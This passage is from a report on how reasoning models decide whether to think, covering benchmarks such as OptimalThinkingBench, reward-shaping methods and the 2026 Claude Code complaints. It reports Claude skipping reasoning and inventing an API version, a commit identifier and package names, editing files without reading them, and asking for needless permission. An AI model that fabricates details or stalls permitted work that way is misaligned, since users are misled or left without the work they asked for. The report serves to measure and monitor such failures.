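The second row should roughly equal forced-thinking accuracy minus free-choice accuracy. If it doesn't, forcing a mode probably changes how the model answers, and the evaluator should look into that before trusting the result.

Harmful skips and wasted thinking need separate rows because the first lowers accuracy and the second wastes compute. Averaging p_T − p_N over all the skipped problems, including the negative values, is better than adding up only the gains from thinking. With eight samples per mode, many problems will show a gain by luck, so adding up only the gains would make any model appear to under-think.

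Results for small groups need extra caution. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), one model at first seemed better at programming in Rust and another at Python, but this pattern disappeared when the experimenters repeated the runs. An evaluator who tests many groups should correct for the number of tests, for instance with Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence as that number grows. The same issue arises when comparing several models on the same problems. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) handles such comparisons with a single statistical model that includes an effect for each question and treats questions from the same subject as related.

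To attribute the loss to the skip bonus, the developer also needs to run the protocol on a model trained the same way but without the bonus. If both models lose ten points per skipped answer but the bonus doubles the skip rate, the bonus has doubled the total loss without making the individual choices worse. If the skip rate is the same but the loss per skipped answer is higher with the bonus, the model trained with it either skips the wrong problems more often or is worse at answering without thinking. Comparing the two models' accuracy when both are forced to answer every problem without thinking shows which.

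## Benchmarks that score over-thinking and under-thinking together

A paired mode test measures how much accuracy one model loses by skipping reasoning. Comparing many models also requires a fixed set of questions and a common score. Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University published OptimalThinkingBench in 2025. It has easy questions, on which long reasoning is mostly wasted, and hard ones, on which too little reasoning lowers accuracy, and it combines the results into one score. The details below come from the October 2025 version.

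### How the questions were chosen

For the easy half, Aggarwal and colleagues had a large language model, Llama-4-Maverick, write questions and answers in 72 subjects, from mechanics to musicology. The answers could be numbers, multiple-choice options, short phrases or longer explanations. The same model then answered each question eight times, and Aggarwal and colleagues kept only the questions for which all eight answers matched the original. This left 1,327 questions, such as how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres. They also added 133 problems from the two easiest levels of MATH.

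The filter removes most ambiguous questions, but it relies on a single model, Llama-4-Maverick, which also marks the answers. If that model makes the same mistake every time, the question stays in the benchmark with a wrong reference answer. Some markings are also debatable. In one example of over-thinking, a model deliberates over which atmospheric layer protects the Earth from ultraviolet light and answers "stratosphere". This counts as wrong because the reference answer is the ozone layer, which lies in the stratosphere.

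Questions that are easy for Llama-4-Maverick can be harder for a small model. Qwen3-1.7B got 89.0% of the easy half right without thinking and 93.8% with thinking, so a small model can under-think even on the easy questions.

Aggarwal and colleagues drew candidates for the hard half from four mathematics benchmarks and 100 kinds of task in Reasoning Gym, a library of programs that generate puzzles and check the solutions. They kept a task only if a small thinking model, Qwen3-1.7B, beat a much larger non-thinking one, Qwen3-235B, by more than 0.1 in accuracy. An appendix gives this threshold as 0.3, but 0.1 is far more plausible because the two models' scores on the finished hard half differ by only 10.3 points.

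The benchmark has 50 puzzles of each of the eleven kinds that passed, which include mazes, Go problems and logic questions. It also has 60 problems from two student competitions, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. The puzzles and the competition problems each make up half of the hard score, so one competition problem counts about nine times as much as one puzzle.

### From thinking tokens to one score

On the easy half, the score depends on both accuracy and the number of thinking tokens. For a budget of t tokens, the accuracy within budget is

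OAA_t = (1/n) × Σ correct_i × [thinking tokens_i < t]

where correct_i is 1 or 0 and the bracket is 1 if the answer stayed within the budget. The easy score is the area under this curve up to 1,000 tokens, divided by 1,000:

AUC = (1/1000) × ∫ OAA_t dt, from t = 0 to 1000

A correct answer that took k thinking tokens counts at every budget above k. The area is therefore the average, over all questions, of

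correct × max(0, 1 − k/1000)

A correct answer earns 1 with no thinking, 0.75 after 250 tokens and nothing after 1,000 or more.

On the hard half, the score is plain accuracy with no charge for tokens. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two halves, which lies closer to the lower one:

F1 = 2 × AUC × accuracy / (AUC + accuracy)

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, got 97.1% of the easy questions right with an average of 154 thinking tokens. If every answer had taken 154 tokens, the area would be 97.1 × 0.846, or 82.1. The published figure is 83.3, probably because a few very long answers raise the average length but can't lose more than their full credit. The model got 57.9% on the hard half, so its combined score is 2 × 83.3 × 57.9 / (83.3 + 57.9) = 68.3.

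### Results for 2025 models

Aggarwal and colleagues report on 33 models, but they count each hybrid model once per mode, so there are 27 distinct models. OpenAI's o3 had the highest combined score, 71.1.

| Model and mode | Easy half, accuracy | Thinking tokens | Easy half, AUC | Hard half, accuracy | Combined F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, thinking | 97.5% | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, thinking | 97.1% | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
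| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 99.3% | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, non-thinking | 97.4% | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 98.3% | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5% | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 96.9% | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9% | 31.7 |

Turning thinking off lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy by 1.4 points on the easy half and 36.6 points on the hard half, yet it raised the combined score from 23.2 to 31.7. Someone choosing a mode by the combined score would turn thinking off, even though the model then fails four out of five hard problems. Detecting under-thinking therefore requires checking accuracy on the hard half separately.

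Aggarwal and colleagues set the mode themselves, so these figures don't show how well a hybrid model chooses.

### Reward shaping, routers and prompts

Aggarwal and colleagues then tested published methods for making reasoning more efficient, using models that other researchers had already trained. L1 and AdaptThink change the reward, VeriThinker trains a model to verify solutions, and model merging combines the weights of a model that reasons at length with those of one that reasons briefly. A fifth method appears in the table under the paper's label, SB-DS.

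| Model | Easy half, accuracy | Easy half, AUC | Hard half, accuracy | Combined F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.5% | 25.4 | 23.6% | 24.5 |
| + VeriThinker | 91.9% | 46.2 | 19.4% | 27.4 |
| + SB-DS | 82.2% | 73.9 | 14.5% | 24.3 |
| + L1 | 91.1% | 19.9 | 21.8% | 20.8 |
| + AdaptThink | 90.8% | 77.2 | 25.4% | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.1% | 16.3 | 47.7% | 24.3 |
| + model merging | 97.6% | 32.4 | 46.5% | 38.2 |
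| + L1 | 97.5% | 24.2 | 34.6% | 28.5 |

Accuracy on the hard half fell in five of the six cases. SB-DS lost nearly 40% of its correct answers there, but its combined score barely moved because it thought so much less on the easy half.

AdaptThink, the only method in the table with a skip bonus, was also the only one to improve on the hard half. Its 1.8-point gain is over a model that did not have the same reinforcement learning, so the gain could hide a loss from skipping. The comparisons with untrained models in AdaptThink's own experiments have the same problem.

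AdaptThink's savings came mostly from mathematics. It cut thinking tokens by 82% across the easy half of the benchmark, but by only 37% on the general questions in that half. If the overall average weights the two sets equally, as the published numbers suggest, thinking on the easy mathematics problems fell from about 1,780 tokens to about 66. The model was trained to skip thinking on mathematics, and this carried over only partly to other subjects.

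A router is a separate model that reads each question and decides whether the main model should think before answering. Averaged over four Qwen3 models, a publicly available router raised the combined score to 46.9, from 24.3 with constant thinking and 23.7 with none. Accuracy on the hard half was 41.7%, against 45.9% with constant thinking and 13.7% with none. Skipping reasoning on a random eighth or so of the hard problems would give the same accuracy. By a similar calculation, the router skipped reasoning on only about half of the easy questions.

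Prompts needed fewer resources and worked surprisingly well. Across three Qwen3 models, an instruction not to overthink cut thinking on the easy half by 23% without changing accuracy there, but lowered accuracy on the hard half from 43.1% to 42.0%. An "Only Answer" prompt did better, cutting thinking by about 26% and raising the average combined score from 26.3 to 36.6, while hard accuracy stayed at about 43%. "Let's think step by step" lengthened thinking on easy questions by 10% and lowered the combined score to 18.3.

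### A worse result for AdaptThink

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark in *Think Right* to test their method, TRAAC, which shortens reasoning more on problems the model usually solves. They compared it with AdaptThink and ordinary GRPO that rewarded correct answers. The table gives accuracy for versions of Qwen3-4B. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard.

| Version | AIME | GPQA Diamond | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | OptimalThinkingBench, hard half |
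|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.6% | 45.2% | 18.3% | 34.3% |
| Reward for correctness | 44.4% | 46.3% | 18.1% | 37.1% |
| Rewards for correctness and brevity | 37.8% | 44.1% | 18.6% | 29.6% |
| AdaptThink | 36.6% | 44.0% | 7.9% | 18.8% |
| TRAAC | 45.5% | 47.2% | 20.6% | 41.1% |

AdaptThink beat the original model by nine points on AIME but lost almost half of its correct answers on the hard half of OptimalThinkingBench. It did worse than the model rewarded for correctness on all four sets. A developer who compared it only with the original model, and only on competition mathematics, would have seen an improvement.

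Under-thinking outside mathematics could explain some of this pattern, but probably not all of it. AdaptThink's accuracy also dropped from 90.0% to 68.8% on the easy half, where questions need little reasoning. The 7B DeepSeek version scored 19.3% on GPQA Diamond, down from 43.6% and below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some answers were probably missing or unreadable. Singh and colleagues don't report skip rates, which would help separate skipped reasoning from general damage to the model.

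These scores can't be compared directly with the 2025 table. Singh and colleagues limited responses to 10,000 tokens, and the original Qwen3-4B averaged 9,200 on AIME, so it must often have hit the limit. Their easy-half scores also fit a ceiling of about 10,000 thinking tokens rather than 1,000, since the original model got an AUC of 80.1 with responses that averaged 1,200 tokens.

In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues also changed the ceiling, setting it for each dataset to the original model's average response length. After their training, Qwen3-32B's AUC rose from 69.2 to 72.3 while its accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.2%. The formula allows AUC to rise while accuracy falls, but the reported numbers should be treated with caution. Qwen3-8B's AUC of 71.6 is higher than its accuracy of 69.9%, which the formula does not allow.

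### What two separate pools leave out

A wrong answer on the hard half may come from skipped reasoning or from a problem too hard for the model in either mode. Qwen3-235B failed 44.5% of the hard half even with thinking on. For a model that chooses its own mode, the evaluator would still need a paired mode test to separate the two causes.

The two halves also look very different. A maze or a Go position is easy to tell from a trivia question. Aggarwal and colleagues compared their router with an "oracle" that always thinks on the hard half and never on the easy half. With that rule, Qwen3-235B would score 70.5, almost as much as o3, but following the rule requires only recognising which half a question came from. A model could score well this way and still skip reasoning on the MISSISSIPPI problem or a sum in base 7, because neither half deliberately includes hard questions that resemble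 easy ones.

Other tests in the same paper suggest that such resemblances matter. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the reasoning of Qwen3 models by about 42 tokens. Models also reasoned much longer on questions with numerical answers, even simple factual ones, with no significant gain in accuracy for four of the five models tested. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the models may respond to surface cues. Their evidence is about over-thinking, but a model that relies on such cues could also think too little when a hard question lacks them.

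Another problem is that the easy half counts only tokens inside the thinking block, so a model that closes the block and reasons in its answer gets full marks for efficiency. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which benchmarks hybrid text-and-image models in thinking and non-thinking modes, warns that a model can satisfy a non-thinking reward while visibly reasoning. Rakotonirina and colleagues avoid this problem by counting every token in the response.

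### Scoring the choice to reason

Lou and colleagues directly scored AdaCoT's choices of when to reason, using 1,000 everyday prompts they had labelled as needing reasoning or not. Recall is the share of prompts needing reasoning on which the model reasoned. Precision is the share of prompts the model reasoned on that needed reasoning. Their F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two, so it measures something different from OptimalThinkingBench's F1.

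They also ran each version twice on 15 public benchmarks, once letting it choose whether to reason and once instructing it to reason every time. The last column of the table gives the resulting loss per answer given without reasoning.

| Penalty for omitted / unnecessary reasoning | Recall, everyday prompts | F1, everyday prompts | Benchmark score, free choice | Benchmark score, always reasoning | Loss per skipped answer |
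|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.322 | 0.484 | 59.7 | 64.8 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.804 | 0.814 | 62.8 | 65.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.716 | 0.789 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.535 | 64.4 | 65.7 | 4.0 |

The first three versions differ only in the penalty for omitted reasoning. As the penalty rose, the loss from letting the model choose whether to reason shrank from 5.1 points to 2.5 and then 0.6, while scores with constant reasoning hardly changed. The effect was clearest on SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs. The three versions reasoned on 1.6%, 44.0% and 94.2% of the tasks and scored 28.8, 35.8 and 37.6. Separate models trained never to reason and always to reason scored 27.0 and 37.7. This is good evidence, though not conclusive with one training run per setting, that a reward can cause under-thinking in a model much larger than those in the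 AdaptThink bonus sweep. AdaCoT has 150 billion parameters, about 15 billion of them active at a time.

The second version has the highest F1 on the everyday prompts, but it lost about four times as much accuracy on the benchmarks as the third. The two tests use different questions, so some disagreement is expected. Like Hybrid Accuracy, this F1 gives harmful and harmless omissions the same weight.

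Lou and colleagues' labelling instructions distinguish questions that need several steps of analysis from those that can be answered by recall. People checked the labels, but a hard question that reads like an easy one could still be mislabelled, and the model would then get credit for skipping reasoning that the question needs.

One variant tests whether a model chooses better if it writes something first. After fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, the model wrote a sentence about the question's difficulty and then decided whether to reason. Recall rose from 0.616 to 0.762, with precision nearly unchanged. Lou and colleagues left this step out of their later training because it adds tokens to every query, including the great majority that need no reasoning.

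### Under-reasoning in agents

Mia and Amini (2026), in *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, measured over-thinking and under-thinking in a tool-using agent. Qwen3.5-4B selected which tools to call, and one of three models, including Qwen3.5-4B itself, wrote the final answer. They tested the agent on MATH-500 and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that often require looking things up. GPT-4.1 then classified each run as having too much, too little or enough reasoning.

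| Final model | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 under-reasoning | MATH-500 runs at token limit | GAIA accuracy | GAIA under-reasoning | GAIA runs at token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87.6% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 12.1% | 37.0% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.8% | 22.0% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 71.5% | 6.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 92.4% | 4.8% | 96.4% | 11.5% | 62.4% | 99.4% |

Every run judged as under-reasoning ended in a wrong or incomplete answer. Mia and Amini say that GPT-4.1 assigned the labels independently of correctness. But if the labels were unrelated to correctness, about half of Llama's 110 under-reasoned answers on MATH-500 would have been right. Much of the link probably comes from the definition of under-reasoning as too little reasoning, evidence or checking for the task, since a right answer suggests that there was enough. The finding therefore can't show that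 more reasoning would have helped.

The 4,096-token limit also makes the under-reasoning counts harder to interpret. Phi-4-reasoning solved all 18 MATH-500 problems that it finished within the limit, so all 24 of its under-reasoning cases on that benchmark must have hit the limit. On GAIA, at least 102 of its 103 under-reasoning cases did. These runs produced thousands of tokens before they were cut off, which is a different failure from skipping reasoning. Mia and Amini acknowledge that they did not vary the limit or separate reasoning failures from tool and retrieval failures.

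### Other benchmarks from 2026

Several recent evaluations cover only over-thinking. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found it in all six models tested on mathematics, science and programming. HRBench, by Ning and colleagues, is more relevant to skipped reasoning because it compares strategies for switching modes, including one in which the model writes down its choice of mode before solving the problem.

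*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a minimum sufficient budget, the least reasoning a model needs to get a question right, which could be used to measure both over-thinking and under-thinking. The evaluation checks the answer after successively longer portions of the model's reasoning. Reasoning past the budget counts as verbose if the answer stays right and as harmful if it turns wrong. A model would be under-thinking if it stopped before reaching the budget. But the method can only examine reasoning that the model has written, so if the model skipped reasoning on a problem, the evaluator would first have to run it again with thinking on.

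## Skipped reasoning in deployed systems

Requests to a commercial product usually come without an answer key, unlike benchmark questions, which are chosen in advance and have known answers. Users also often can't see whether the model reasoned. The best-documented case of skipped reasoning in such a product is probably that of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in early 2026.

### Who decides how much the model thinks

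According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides whether and how much to think on each request, a feature Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. Developers can influence this with an effort setting, which has five levels from low to max. At low effort, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, and at high effort it thinks on most requests that would benefit from it. No level guarantees that it will think. When Claude makes a series of tool calls, it does most of its reasoning right after the user's message and can skip it on later steps, even at max effort. It also tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer.

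The effort setting affects how many files Claude reads and how much it verifies, as well as how much it reasons, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Effort* warns that Haiku 5.5, a small model, is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort when it works from a long agent prompt. Most Claude models default to high effort, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium, so a developer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting the effort drops from high to medium. This doesn't necessarily mean less reasoning, because the same level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models.

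In ChatGPT, OpenAI has moved from choosing the model automatically toward letting the user decide. GPT-5 launched with a router that picked a model for each request, and OpenAI then added manual modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI kept the router and also let the fast model decide when to think, according to Willison's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*.

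GPT-6 users set the thinking level on a slider. According to OpenAI's October 2026 help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the fastest setting, Instant, does not move to a higher level for complex requests on the Plus and Pro plans. ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety. The November version of the page describes a setting for business customers that lets Instant think more when needed. A hasty answer to a hard question on a Plus plan may therefore reflect the level the user picked. With automatic thinking turned on, it could also mean that the system misjudged the question.

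### The Claude Code complaints

Claude Code began using adaptive thinking by default on February 9, 2026, with the release of Opus 4.6. Earlier models used a fixed thinking budget. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude had been slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. These details come from Anthropic's April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Between March 5 and 12, Claude Code also stopped showing the model's reasoning in the interface and in the transcripts saved on users' machines, according to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an engineer's account of the episode.

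In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions from January to March. Laurenzo estimated that Claude's thinking depth had fallen by about 67% by late February. Claude also went from reading 6.6 files per edit to 2.0, and in the later period it made a third of its edits without first reading the file. Laurenzo concluded that Claude could no longer do complex engineering, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026).

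Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Hacker News that hiding the reasoning had changed only the display and had probably skewed the analysis. Cherny named adaptive thinking and the lower default effort as the changes that could have reduced thinking. The dates fit adaptive thinking better, because if thinking depth had already fallen by late February, the March changes to the default and the display could not have caused it. The estimate of 67% could also be wrong.

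Some users reported the same trouble at high effort, and one sent in five transcripts. Cherny read them and confirmed that every request had asked for high effort. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented a version of the Stripe payment API, the end of a git commit identifier and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny wrote that the data pointed to adaptive thinking "under-allocating reasoning on certain turns" and that Anthropic was investigating with its model team. In the meantime, users could turn on a setting that forces a fixed reasoning budget.

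In the postmortem, Anthropic traced the complaints to three product changes and said that its API, the interface through which developers use the models directly, was not affected. None of the three changes explains the missing reasoning in the five transcripts well:

| Change | In effect | Could it explain the transcripts? |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | No, these sessions asked for high effort |
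| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Perhaps the errors, but probably not the missing reasoning |
| Instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to 20 | No, Cherny had read the transcripts by April 7 |

The bug removed old reasoning from Claude's context, so Claude might have lost information it had looked up and made up a replacement. But as Anthropic describes the bug, Claude could still produce new reasoning.

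Anthropic's postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking or turns without reasoning, so it neither confirms nor withdraws Cherny's diagnosis. Its statement about the API doesn't settle the question either, because the model controls when reasoning is skipped, and an API that worked as designed would still return turns without any.

Anthropic does not appear to have published what its model team found. In mid-April, Cherny ruled out adaptive thinking as the cause of a separate complaint, that users were exhausting their quotas too quickly, according to *Thinking Depth Regression*. Anthropic wrote in *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (April 16, 2026) that adaptive thinking had improved and that the new model was less prone to over-thinking, but it did not discuss under-thinking. Opus 4.7 dropped fixed thinking budgets, and the setting Cherny had suggested has no effect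 on that model or several later ones, according to *Claude Code token & thinking limits*.

The documentation is still inconsistent about whether Claude always thinks at high effort. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* states in one place that Claude "always thinks" at this level and in another that it almost always does. Cherny had found turns without reasoning at high effort, and Anthropic's current documentation states that thinking is not guaranteed.

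### What five transcripts can show

Cherny could see whether Claude had reasoned on each turn, so the comment is useful evidence. It shows that skipped reasoning and invented details occurred together in one user's sessions. We can't judge how strong the link is because Cherny did not report how many turns without reasoning were correct. Agents take many routine steps, so there could be many such turns. If half of all turns had no reasoning, three errors occurring at random would all fall on those turns 12.5% of the time. If 90% had none, this would happen 73% of the time. Cherny also did not say how Claude did on turns with only a little reasoning.

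On the other hand, if Claude skips reasoning mostly on easy turns, as AutoThink's models did on easy problems, those turns should contain fewer errors than other turns. In that case, finding all the fabrications in those turns is more suspicious than the simple calculation suggests.

Even a strong link between skipped reasoning and errors would not show that reasoning would have prevented the errors. Claude cannot derive a commit identifier by reasoning and has to look it up. Reasoning might have helped Claude notice this and run a command. Testing this would require rerunning the same turns with reasoning on, and nobody has published such a test.

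Users who tried the fixed budget reported mixed results. The person who had sent the transcripts soon posted on the same thread that the results were just as poor, and described a session in which Claude kept correcting itself before finding the answer. Another user saw a large improvement. A third reported no invented details in 20 hours of use, but used 30% to 40% more tokens, according to *Thinking Depth Regression*. These users worked on different tasks and had no comparison runs. On Opus 4.6, the setting also removes reasoning between tool calls, so it changes more than the size of the budget.

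The evidence about training is weaker still. Anthropic has not published the rewards it used to teach Claude when to think, so a skip bonus is only one possible explanation. Another is the system prompt, where a single line can change how often Claude thinks, according to Anthropic's documentation. Claude Code adds its own system prompt to every session, and that prompt could have raised the skip rate without any change in training. Users also suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company denied this, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), but its denial was about the changes to Claude Code, not the model's training.

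### What an operator can monitor

Anthropic had trouble finding these problems even with full access to its systems. At first, neither its staff's everyday use nor its evaluations reproduced the reported problems. The instruction to keep messages short passed several weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop on one evaluation appeared only when Anthropic later ran a broader set. A company that builds a product on someone else's model will probably need to monitor its own traffic as well as benchmark scores.

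The simplest measure is the skip rate. Claude's API reports the number of thinking tokens for each response, and if Claude skipped thinking, the response contains no thinking block, even when the operator has chosen not to receive the thinking text. A block can also be missing because a developer changed the thinking setting partway through a turn. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the API then silently turns thinking off for that request.

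Counting thinking blocks can also make the skip rate look too low. Several recent Claude models write short progress notes for the user between tool calls, and the API returns these as thinking blocks too. By default, both kinds of block arrive empty and look the same. A beta display option fills in the progress notes but leaves the reasoning blocks empty, so an operator can tell most of them apart.

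An overall skip rate would rise if users started having longer conversations, since Claude thinks less as a conversation goes on. It is better to calculate the rate separately for each type of task and compare turns at similar points in a conversation. A jump in the skip rate on debugging requests, measured on the first response to each user message, would then be worth investigating.

Next, the operator can record errors on turns without reasoning. In programming, failed tests, user corrections and identifiers that don't exist are fairly easy to detect. Some warning signs don't require access to the reasoning. Ben Vanik, who did the data analysis for Laurenzo's report, wrote a script that flagged phrases typical of Claude stopping early or asking for needless permission. It found none before March 8 and 173 in the following 17 days. An operator could also flag edits to files that the model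 has not read. The operator can use these signs to decide where to look, but they can have other causes, such as the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, and a high error rate after skipping may only mean that the questions were hard.

To measure the harm, the operator needs to run the paired mode test on a random sample of real turns, restoring an agent's files and tools before each run. The current models make the test difficult because they don't let developers fully control the mode. The table combines the settings in Anthropic's documentation with those in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*:

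| Model | Can a developer turn thinking off? |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes, apart from progress notes between tool calls, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes |

Forcing thinking on is the harder part for Claude. All four Claude models in the table reject fixed thinking budgets, and no effort level guarantees that they will think. To encourage thinking, Anthropic suggests that the operator add "Please think hard before responding." to the user's message. Raising the effort level also works, but it changes how many files Claude reads and how much it checks, so a gain in accuracy might not come from the reasoning.

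Suppose an operator reruns a sample of turns twice, once unchanged and once with the added sentence. Without the sentence, Claude thinks on 40% of the turns and gets 80% of all turns right. With it, Claude thinks on 90% and gets 84% right. The sentence made Claude think on an additional half of the turns and raised overall accuracy by four points, so thinking raised accuracy on those additional turns by about eight points. This assumes that the sentence improves answers only by making Claude think. The calculation has to include the turns on which Claude skipped thinking despite the sentence. These are probably the easiest turns, so leaving them out would make the set with the sentence harder than the unchanged set.

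Ordinary users can do much less of this. Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning through its API. Developers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but newer Claude models omit it by default. A summary can show roughly what Claude considered, but if it doesn't mention a check, readers can't tell whether Claude skipped the check or the summary left it out. Asking Claude to include its reasoning in the answer may not help, because several of the newest models can refuse such requests. In the Claude Code dispute, Laurenzo had only the transcripts saved by the program, while Cherny could consult Anthropic's own records, so users had no way to check how often Claude had skipped reasoning.
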